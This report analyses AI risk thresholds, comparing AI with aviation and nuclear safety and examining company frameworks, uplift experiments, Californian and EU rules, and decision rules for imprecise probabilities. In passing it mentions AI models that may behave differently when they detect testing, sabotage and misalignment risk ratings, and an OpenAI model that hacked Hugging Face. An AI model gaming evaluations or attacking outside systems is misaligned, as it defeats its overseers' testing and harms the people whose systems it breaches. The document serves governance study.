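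Their results suggest that the uncertainty in the worked example was, if anything, too small. A factor of three may be realistic for the chance of success, but experts seem to know even less about how many people will try. Uplift trials do not reduce the uncertainty about how many will try, because they measure only how well people perform once they have agreed to take part.

Multiplying separate estimates also assumes that the factors are unrelated. Suppose attackers make one attempt a year if the chance of success is 0.1% and three if it is 0.3%, and that the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying the averages, two attempts at 0.2%, gives 0.4% a year. The correct figure is 0.5%, the average of 0.1% and 0.9%, because attackers make more attempts when each is more likely to succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22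 experts, points out that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and that most current models assume none are.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each factor's probability depends on other factors, and applies them to AI-assisted phishing. Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of probabilities someone has to supply can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave probabilities for different levels of harm from each type of AI risk over five years. As with the forecasts of extinction, there are few outcomes to check these estimates against.

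### How engineers arrive at one in a billion

Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so manufacturers cannot use test flights to confirm that a design meets this limit.

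Aviation regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit partly from accident statistics. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an arbitrary round number, and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight-hours for each.

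Engineers show that a design meets such a limit by breaking a rare failure down into events common enough to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nuclear industry does this. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and works back to the parts that could have caused the failure. The probabilities come from operating records, component tests and expert judgment.

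Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 100. Engineers can measure both rates. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, so the reactor will lose all cooling once in 100,000 years. If instead one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake repeated on each, both will fail about one time in 1,000, and the reactor will lose all cooling about once in 10,000 years. The two estimates use the same data on single pumps and differ only in their assumption about how often the pumps fail together.

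Nuclear regulators compare such results with limits on the risk to the public. Britain's regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Neither industry relies on probabilities alone. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety program goes further and doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead show by inspection and testing that the hull and its fittings meet fixed requirements. The Navy started the program after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and no submarine certified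 under it has sunk.

### Predicted and actual accidents

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. At that rate, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%.

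The managers' figure reflected confidence in the program more than analysis of its parts. About 1 in 25 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, had failed, and that base rate alone would have been a warning. After *Challenger*, NASA gradually adopted the nuclear industry's methods. Near the end of the program, its analysts estimated that the risk had been about 1 in 10 on early flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90. These estimates fit the record far better than the managers' figure, but the analysts made them after both Shuttle losses, when the causes were known.

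The main prediction for nuclear power came from the Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975. It was the first study to apply event trees and fault trees to whole reactors on a large scale, and it estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The table compares that rate with the approximate record since commercial nuclear power began.

| Reactors | Years of operation | Core melts expected | Core melts observed |
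|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 (Three Mile Island, 1979) |
| Worldwide | 20,000 | 1 | 5, in three accidents |

The worldwide count adds Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. It leaves out several smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, mostly at early or experimental reactors.

The US record is compatible with the prediction, which implies a 22% chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years. But with only one accident, the record is also compatible with any rate from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 a year. If the prediction was right, the chance of three or more accidents worldwide was about 8%. The chance of five independent core melts was only 0.4%, but the three at Fukushima had the same cause. The study also examined only two American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different. The prediction was probably too low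 for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but this is a much smaller error than that of the Shuttle managers, who were wrong by a factor of about 1,500.

At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. This is the kind of shared failure that made the pump example ten times more dangerous. Analysts with excellent data on generators can still miss such a failure if they underestimate the size of the largest wave.

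Similarly, two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within two years of the model's first commercial flight, after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The fleet had flown far fewer than ten million hours, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would have had less than a 1% chance of happening even once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem, so it hadn't classed the failure as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit didn't apply.

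### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI developers have no failure records comparable to those for pumps and valves. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that risk thresholds work in aviation because regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. It describes capability thresholds as a workable compromise until better methods exist for AI. Jackson and colleagues add that records of cyberattacks usually don't show whether AI contributed. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to learn how often attacks succeed without it, which is the baseline for any estimate of uplift.

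Testers can quickly collect data on some steps in an attack. For example, they can have a model attempt the same break-in on a simulated network thousands of times and count its successes. These tests don't measure how many people would want to attack a hospital or how hard defenders would fight back.

A second difference is that attackers choose what to do. Suppose a reactor has three equally likely ways to fail. If engineers eliminate one, they remove a third of the risk, because the other two don't become more common in response. If an attacker has three equally good methods and a company blocks one, the attacker can switch to another, and the risk may hardly fall. Anyone who modelled the methods as independent accidents would still calculate a reduction of a third. Unlike reactor parts, AI models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

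Touzet and colleagues think AI should follow other industries in combining probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. But while an engineer can show that a hull will withstand a given pressure, AI developers can't yet prove that a model will never do a particular thing, because they train it instead of assembling it from parts they understand. AI therefore depends more on probability estimates than aviation or nuclear power does, even though its estimates are worse.

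Researchers disagree about what to conclude. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on domestic safety rules is mostly optimistic about building on nuclear regulation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) agrees that nuclear safety is the right standard, but argues that AI companies have borrowed its vocabulary for speculative thresholds that society never accepted. At a meeting on AI thresholds in early 2025, some experts said AI is too new and too general for probabilistic limits. According to the OECD's account, the reply was that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

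The history of nuclear regulation supports that reply. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and that nobody could say whether its estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 US regulators withdrew their endorsement of the study's summary. Even so, they proposed numerical safety goals in 1983 and adopted them in 1986, when they still had very little evidence about how often reactor cores melt.

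The study also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a reactor's largest pipes, which regulators had concentrated on. Two months after the regulators withdrew their endorsement, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Nobody could confirm the study's calibration, but it discriminated well between kinds of accident, which is what engineers need to decide what to fix first. In 1988 US regulators asked every nuclear plant to search for its own weaknesses in a similar way, and many plants found and corrected some.

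Numerical goals may therefore have made reactors safer mainly by forcing operators to do the analysis. This is hard to prove, because operator training and information sharing between plants also improved after Three Mile Island. But it would explain how a limit can help even when nobody can tell whether a plant meets it.

An AI risk threshold could have the same effect. To claim that a model adds less than 0.2 percentage points of risk, a company would have to write down how many attackers it expects, what stops them now and which of those obstacles the model removes. Outsiders could then dispute each figure separately, which is one reason Murray and colleagues give for publishing their numbers. The benefit depends on someone having the power to reject an estimate with no analysis behind it. NASA's managers also had a precise figure, but it led to no analysis because they didn't have to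 justify it to anyone before *Challenger* exploded.

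## Thresholds in company frameworks and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. All three describe dangerous capabilities, but none gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The laws that followed give numbers for deaths and damage but describe probability in words.

### What the three frameworks contain

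| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four levels of capability or use | "High" and "Critical" capability | "Critical capability levels" |
| Limit on the probability of harm | None | None | None |
| What prompts action | A judgment based on tests and other evidence | Test results and expert judgment | "Early warning" test results |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Internal governance bodies |

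The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations that use them, and one for automated research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the speed of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. These numbers measure what a model can do, and the policy has no equivalent numbers for how likely a model is to cause harm.

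Anthropic thinks that once a model crosses a threshold, its developer should make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. For the first weapons threshold, the developer would have to show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone, because if one company paused, less careful rivals might set the pace of AI development.

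OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also defines its thresholds in words. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented routes. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. The framework gives numbers for what counts as severe harm, but not for how low the risk must be.

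Google DeepMind comes closest to including probability. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the biological threshold if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying that definition requires at least a rough probability estimate, but the framework doesn't specify how much expected harm is too much.

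### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold it may not have crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, the policy had also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, and to treat the model as having crossed them if it couldn't.

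Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the results of the most relevant experiment. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used the internet, and other participants had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70-fold |
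| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53-fold |
| Threshold for ASL-3 safeguards | 70% | 2.8-fold |

(The 70% is 2.8 times the control group's score.)

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its margin of error (50% to 76%) includes the threshold. Sonnet 4's margin ends at 53%. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

In addition to the experiment, biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 over several days and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But they also found errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding, and every plan in the experiment contained a critical failure.

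The wording of the rule can determine which models need safeguards. In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors and an exact control score, the chance that Opus 4's true score was at least 70% is about 15% if the ±13 points are a 95% confidence interval, and about 30% if they are one standard error. For Sonnet 4, the chance is at most about 0.5%. A rule that required safeguards only when a model had "more likely than not" crossed the threshold would have exempted both. Anthropic's rule covered Opus 4 and exempted Sonnet 4, which on these figures is consistent with treating a 0.5% chance as ruled out and a 15% chance as too high. Anthropic didn't publish a cutoff, so outsiders can only infer one from such decisions.

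These are probabilities of having crossed a threshold on a test, which are very different from probabilities of an attack. The 2.8-fold threshold also involves an unstated judgment about risk, because the danger that a given uplift adds depends on how likely an attack was without the model.

### Who has to prove what

"More likely than not" is a sensible standard when both kinds of error are equally bad, but for Opus 4 they weren't. Unnecessary filters would block some biologists' legitimate questions, whereas a model that lacked necessary filters might help someone start an epidemic. Anthropic could also add the filters without withholding the model, so it had good reason to add them even if the chance they were needed was well below 50%.

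The wording matters most when the probability is imprecise, because the side that has to prove its claim may be unable to. Suppose evaluators can say only that the chance a model has crossed a threshold is between 5% and 60%. Under a "more likely than not" rule, people who want safeguards have to show that the chance is above 50%. They can't, so the company releases the model without safeguards. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, people who want to release the model without safeguards have to show that the chance is very low. They can't show that with the same evidence, so the company adds safeguards.

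The burden of proof also affects how carefully companies test. A company that needs safeguards only after someone proves danger benefits from vague tests, because inconclusive results don't trigger the requirement. If the company must instead rule out danger, it has a reason to test precisely, since only a precise result lets it avoid the safeguards.

The "cannot rule out" rule becomes less useful when tests are too easy for developers to rule anything out. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If no test can show that a capable model is safe, the rule applies to every such model, whether or not it is dangerous.

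Other companies have reasoned as Anthropic did. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The safeguards a company decides to add may not cover every use of its model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. An estimate of the remaining risk should therefore include the chance that a safeguard is switched off, as well as the chance that someone defeats it.

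### What happened to the rule

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's tests of its Mythos Preview model, the new approach puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. The policy no longer generally requires an affirmative case that a model is far from every threshold, but parts of that requirement remain.

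In practice, Anthropic has not shifted the burden of proof for biological weapons. According to its February report, every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's gets ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reserves the expensive planning experiment for weaker models, to test whether they need those safeguards. The threshold for sabotage is also low, because it covers AI systems that could "plausibly" carry it out.

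For automated research, the burden of proof has moved the other way. A model crosses that threshold only if Anthropic determines that it meets the definition, so an unclear result leaves the model below the threshold. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. The July revision specified that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

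The same is true of Anthropic's promises to delay development. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether such a condition applies. It can therefore continue when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas it had to add safeguards when it was uncertain about Opus 4. Under the policy, Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances but is no longer required to.

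### OpenAI's 25 days of doubt

OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to a model called Astra in August 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

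These precautions slowed development and required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was one reason for these measures, and another was that a different OpenAI model had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

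On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. A company that had waited for proof would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker security. But one success doesn't show how often such precautions turn out to be needed. The Opus 4 case, however, remained unclear. In February 2026, nine months after that decision, Anthropic still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed.

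OpenAI had also left itself little time to decide what the threshold should require. When it rewrote its framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet specified the response to a Critical capability, the highest threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's public release two days after the company confirmed that the model had reached that threshold. Reaching it led to stronger protections against harmful hacking but didn't prevent the release.

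### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic also publishes ratings of the risk that remains after safeguards. These are its ratings for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals its developers didn't intend.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
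| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Models in use by mid-July, including an unreleased one | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, and the company's later reports gave the others. In April Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than earlier models but still rated the risk "very low", so that label covers a range of unknown width. The June rating first appeared as "low" in the report's summary, which Anthropic (2026) later corrected to match the "very low" in the main text. Before the correction, readers could see that the two passages disagreed but couldn't tell which was right.

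The August change is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It also quotes the company as saying it is less confident than before about its unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. As the blogger thezvi details in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic reasoned that the risk was still very low but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A one-word rating can't show whether the risk has grown or only the uncertainty. With a range of probabilities, Anthropic could have kept the middle of its estimate and widened the ends.

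According to thezvi, Anthropic defines this risk as an expected value based on the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic then rates these factors in words. For example, it calls severe, undetected misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0.1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" could leave 20% to 50% of the harm unprevented, multiplying the two percentages gives anywhere from 0.02% to 2.5%, a range of more than a hundredfold.

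The ratings commit Anthropic to very little. Its policy requires each report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it doesn't name a rating at which the company must stop. Moving from "very low" to "low" doesn't trigger any particular safeguard either. In February, Anthropic rated its risks "low" and concluded from this that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". If the risk from the whole industry is judged high, and Anthropic justifies continuing mainly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger from competitors' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

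Outsiders can still examine the reasoning. METR reviewed the February rating of "very low" for automated research, using some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report didn't adequately support the rating, which doesn't imply that METR would have chosen a higher one. Without a number, it is hard to say how much stronger the argument needed to be, since showing that a risk is below 1% takes much less evidence than showing that it is below 0.01%.

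### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Developers of the most capable models must estimate both the probability and the severity of each major risk. They may express each estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "unlikely".

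Developers must also define "risk tiers" for each of four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a level that the model hasn't reached. Developers may include a probability in a tier's definition but don't have to. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the code bars them from going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable by the standard they have chosen.

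The code's most useful addition is a safety margin, which replaces "cannot rule out" with a number that others can check. Developers must allow for the possibility that a model will improve after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that safeguards will fail. If a tier begins at 2.8-fold uplift and the true uplift could be 20% higher than an experiment shows, the developer should act at a measured uplift of about 2.3-fold. Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53-fold would have exceeded that limit.

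The code also lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a reason to adjust the margin, which is close to a request for a calibration record. A developer whose earlier models were more capable than its tests suggested should leave a wider margin next time. Developers can build this record because they test new models every few months, whereas catastrophes are too rare to provide one.

### California, New York and a draft federal bill

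California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

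The law gives exact limits for the harm but describes its probability only as "material". A 1% chance of 60 deaths has an expected toll of 0.6, and a 0.001% chance of 100 million deaths has an expected toll of 1,000, yet a developer might call the first risk material and the second negligible. Courts may not accept that. In US securities law, whether a possible event is material depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude, and a judge who borrowed that test would consider the second risk more important. Applying the test would still require someone to estimate the probability.

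SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, and to follow what they publish. It doesn't set a level of risk above which models are prohibited.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, which covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. "Unreasonable" was as vague as "material", but the ban could have stopped a release. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely adopts California's definition and drops the ban.

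Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" differently, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and the company handles SB 53 in a separate document. Anthropic's rating of "low" therefore doesn't apply to incidents that kill 50 people, which could be much more likely.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. "Imminent" refers to timing, so a serious risk may never qualify. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study put the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. At that rate the average wait for the first such epidemic would be 67 years, so a court might reasonably find that the risk wasn't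 imminent, even though the expected toll is at least 1,500 deaths a year.

The draft would also put the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 suggested that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, and with evidence like that the government would almost certainly lose. This may be deliberate, since blocking a model is much harsher than adding filters to it and a mistaken ban would do a lot of harm. But the burden of proof determines only how sure a court must be, not how large the risk must be. A judge could be convinced that a model adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and still not know whether 1% is enough to justify blocking it. SB 53 specifies only the size of the harm, but a complete rule would also need to specify its probability and the confidence required in that probability.

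### Whether to leave probability out

One reason to leave probability out of thresholds is that companies could manipulate their estimates, and catastrophes are too rare to prove a convenient estimate wrong. By contrast, another laboratory can repeat an experiment on uplift. Putting a number on a guess may also make it seem more reliable than it is.

Nobody can check verbal thresholds such as "very low" or "sufficiently minimized" against outcomes either, which weakens the case for preferring them to numbers. Verbal thresholds also don't prevent manipulation. According to thezvi, if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would probably change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. In the same post, thezvi expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it, and credits Anthropic and OpenAI with good release decisions so far.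 This is somewhat reassuring, but it means relying more on the companies' judgment than on their rules.

Without a number, readers also can't tell how much risk a company accepts. Anthropic's "low" could be a higher or lower probability than the one left after OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. A regulator therefore can't add the two to find the total, which matters because several "low" risks could add up to one that few people would accept.

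The objection about manipulation is strongest when a company's permission to release a model depends automatically on a number, and much weaker when the company only has to disclose the number. Anthropic could publish the range of probabilities it means by "very low" and still base its decisions on capability tests, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A company could still choose a flattering range, but it would have to defend that range to reviewers such as METR and explain any change between reports.

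## A release decision when the probability is only a range

If Anthropic replaced "very low" with a range of probabilities, a regulator would still have to turn that range into a yes or a no. Suppose a company wants to release an AI system whose benefits are worth 1 unit, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, releasing the system is worth 1 − 100*p* units on average, and withholding it is worth 0, so the break-even probability is 1%. After reading every forecast and test result, the regulator thinks the evidence supports only a range of 0.01% to 10%.

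If the whole range were above 1%, the regulator would refuse the release under any sensible rule. Because the range includes 1%, the decision depends on which rule the regulator uses. The regulator can't avoid deciding, since withholding the system is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk to the *Challenger* accident, argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgments because they have nothing better.

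### Five rules for the same range

| Rule | Probability used | Average value of releasing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with probabilities spread evenly on a log scale | 1.45% (the mean) | −0.45 | Do not release |
| Median of the same spread | 0.32% | +0.68 | Release |
| Worst case in the range | 10% | −9 | Do not release |
| Permit whatever some probability in the range favors | Any | −9 to +0.99 | Either |
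| Weighted mix of best and worst cases | 0.01% and 10% | Depends on the weights | Release only if the worst case gets less than about 10% of the weight |

Spreading the probabilities evenly on a log scale gives equal chances to the intervals 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%. The mean is the width of the full range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its ends, or 9.99% / ln(1,000), which is 1.45%. It is more sensitive to the top of the range than to the bottom. If the top were 5% instead of 10%, the mean would be 0.80% and the regulator would allow the release. Lowering the bottom tenfold, to 0.001%, would reduce the mean only to 1.09%. A company that wants permission should therefore focus on ruling out the high values.

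The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest. The expected value of releasing could be as low as −9, and withholding is always worth 0, so the rule favors withholding. It would allow the release if the benefits were large enough, for example 11 units. But it depends only on the top of the probability range, so whoever can argue for a higher top controls the decision.

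Under the permissive rule, the regulator may release the system because *p* might be 0.01%, or withhold it because *p* might be 10%. A law could then settle the decision by specifying who has to prove what.

The last rule gives a weight *w* to the worst case and the remaining weight to the best case. The release goes ahead if 0.99 × (1 − *w*) is more than 9*w*, so *w* must be below 9.9%. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a related rule, proposed by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, that weighs a best estimate against the worst case. For the release to go ahead under this rule, the best estimate needs at least 93% of the weight if it is the median, and no weighting is enough if it is the mean.

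### Why the mean and the median disagree

On the log-scale spread, *p* has a two-in-three chance of being below 1%, and in those cases the release is worth 0.785 units on average. In the remaining third of cases it loses 2.91 units on average, which brings the overall average to −0.45 units. The median shows that the release would more likely than not be worthwhile, while the mean also includes the size of the regulator's loss when it isn't.

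Someone who maximizes expected value has to use the mean of *p*, because the value of releasing, 1 − 100*p*, falls in a straight line as *p* rises. Its average therefore depends only on the mean, whatever the shape of the spread. Suppose the regulator released 1,000 systems whose risks were spread in this way. They would bring 1,000 units of benefit and about 14.5 catastrophes, which would do 1,450 units of harm. A regulator who relied on the median would expect only about three catastrophes.

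This disagreement matters in a well-known argument about AI. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization that had said an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps that would lead from the invention of human-level AI to an existential catastrophe caused by an out-of-control system. A computer then randomly picked one person's estimate for each step, multiplied the six estimates, and repeated this 5,000 times.

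About half of the simulated risks were below 3%. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, a geometric mean calculated from odds. Very high risks have much less influence on this mean than on the simple mean, which was about 9.7%.

Multiplying uncertain probabilities produces many low results, because one low estimate can reduce the product by a larger factor than one high estimate can raise it. If all six estimates are 60%, the risk is 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the risk to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

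Bates took the method from a 2018 paper on why humans have found no alien civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be no surprise. That is a good reason to distrust an average number of civilizations, but not an average of probabilities. If a coin toss decided whether a system's risk of catastrophe was 0.2% or 4%, the chance of catastrophe before the toss would be 2.1%.

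In about 5% of Bates's simulated cases, the risk was 50% or more. Those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average risk, so 1.6% can't be the right number for a single decision-maker who accepts the simulation.

Until the regulator learns whether the system is in the low-risk or high-risk group, it has to make one decision that covers both. Bates thinks the spread matters more than the choice of average, and compares relying on an average to selling trousers for people with 1.97 legs. The regulator's situation is different, because a shop can see how many legs each customer has.

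A geometric mean may still be useful at an earlier stage. Some forecasters recommend it for combining different people's estimates of the same quantity, where a few extreme answers may be mistakes. A regulator could combine experts' estimates that way and then take the simple mean over the remaining uncertainty.

The simulation also assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated, and Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" if they are related. Suppose half the respondents give each of two steps a 10% probability and the other half give each step 90%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean risk of 25%, while keeping each person's answers together gives 41%.

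### The case for leaving the range as a range

To calculate a mean, the regulator had to spread probability across the range, and the evidence didn't determine how. Spreading it evenly on an ordinary scale instead of a log scale gives a mean of 5%. Some philosophers conclude that the regulator shouldn't have a single probability.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects the view that a credence can be a range, but gives an example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing in the evidence seems to favor 54% over 18% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste, and a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would be in the same position. Isaac Levi thought that a person could judge, after careful reflection, that any exact number would be arbitrary. James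 Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and holds that vague evidence makes an exact credence irrational. Some other defenders of imprecision say only that a range is permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a belief that spans a range of probabilities to a committee whose members each hold a different exact probability. When the members disagree about which action is better, the person has no preference between them, which differs from thinking the actions are equally good. If the regulator believed *p* was exactly 1%, releasing and withholding would be tied, and raising the benefits from 1 unit to 1.1 would make releasing better. With a range of 0.01% to 10%, some committee members would still oppose the release after the same increase.

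Another argument comes from how people bet. In a version of Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. The worst-case rule fits both, because there might be no blue marbles, which favors betting on red, and there might be no yellow ones, which favors betting on "blue or yellow".

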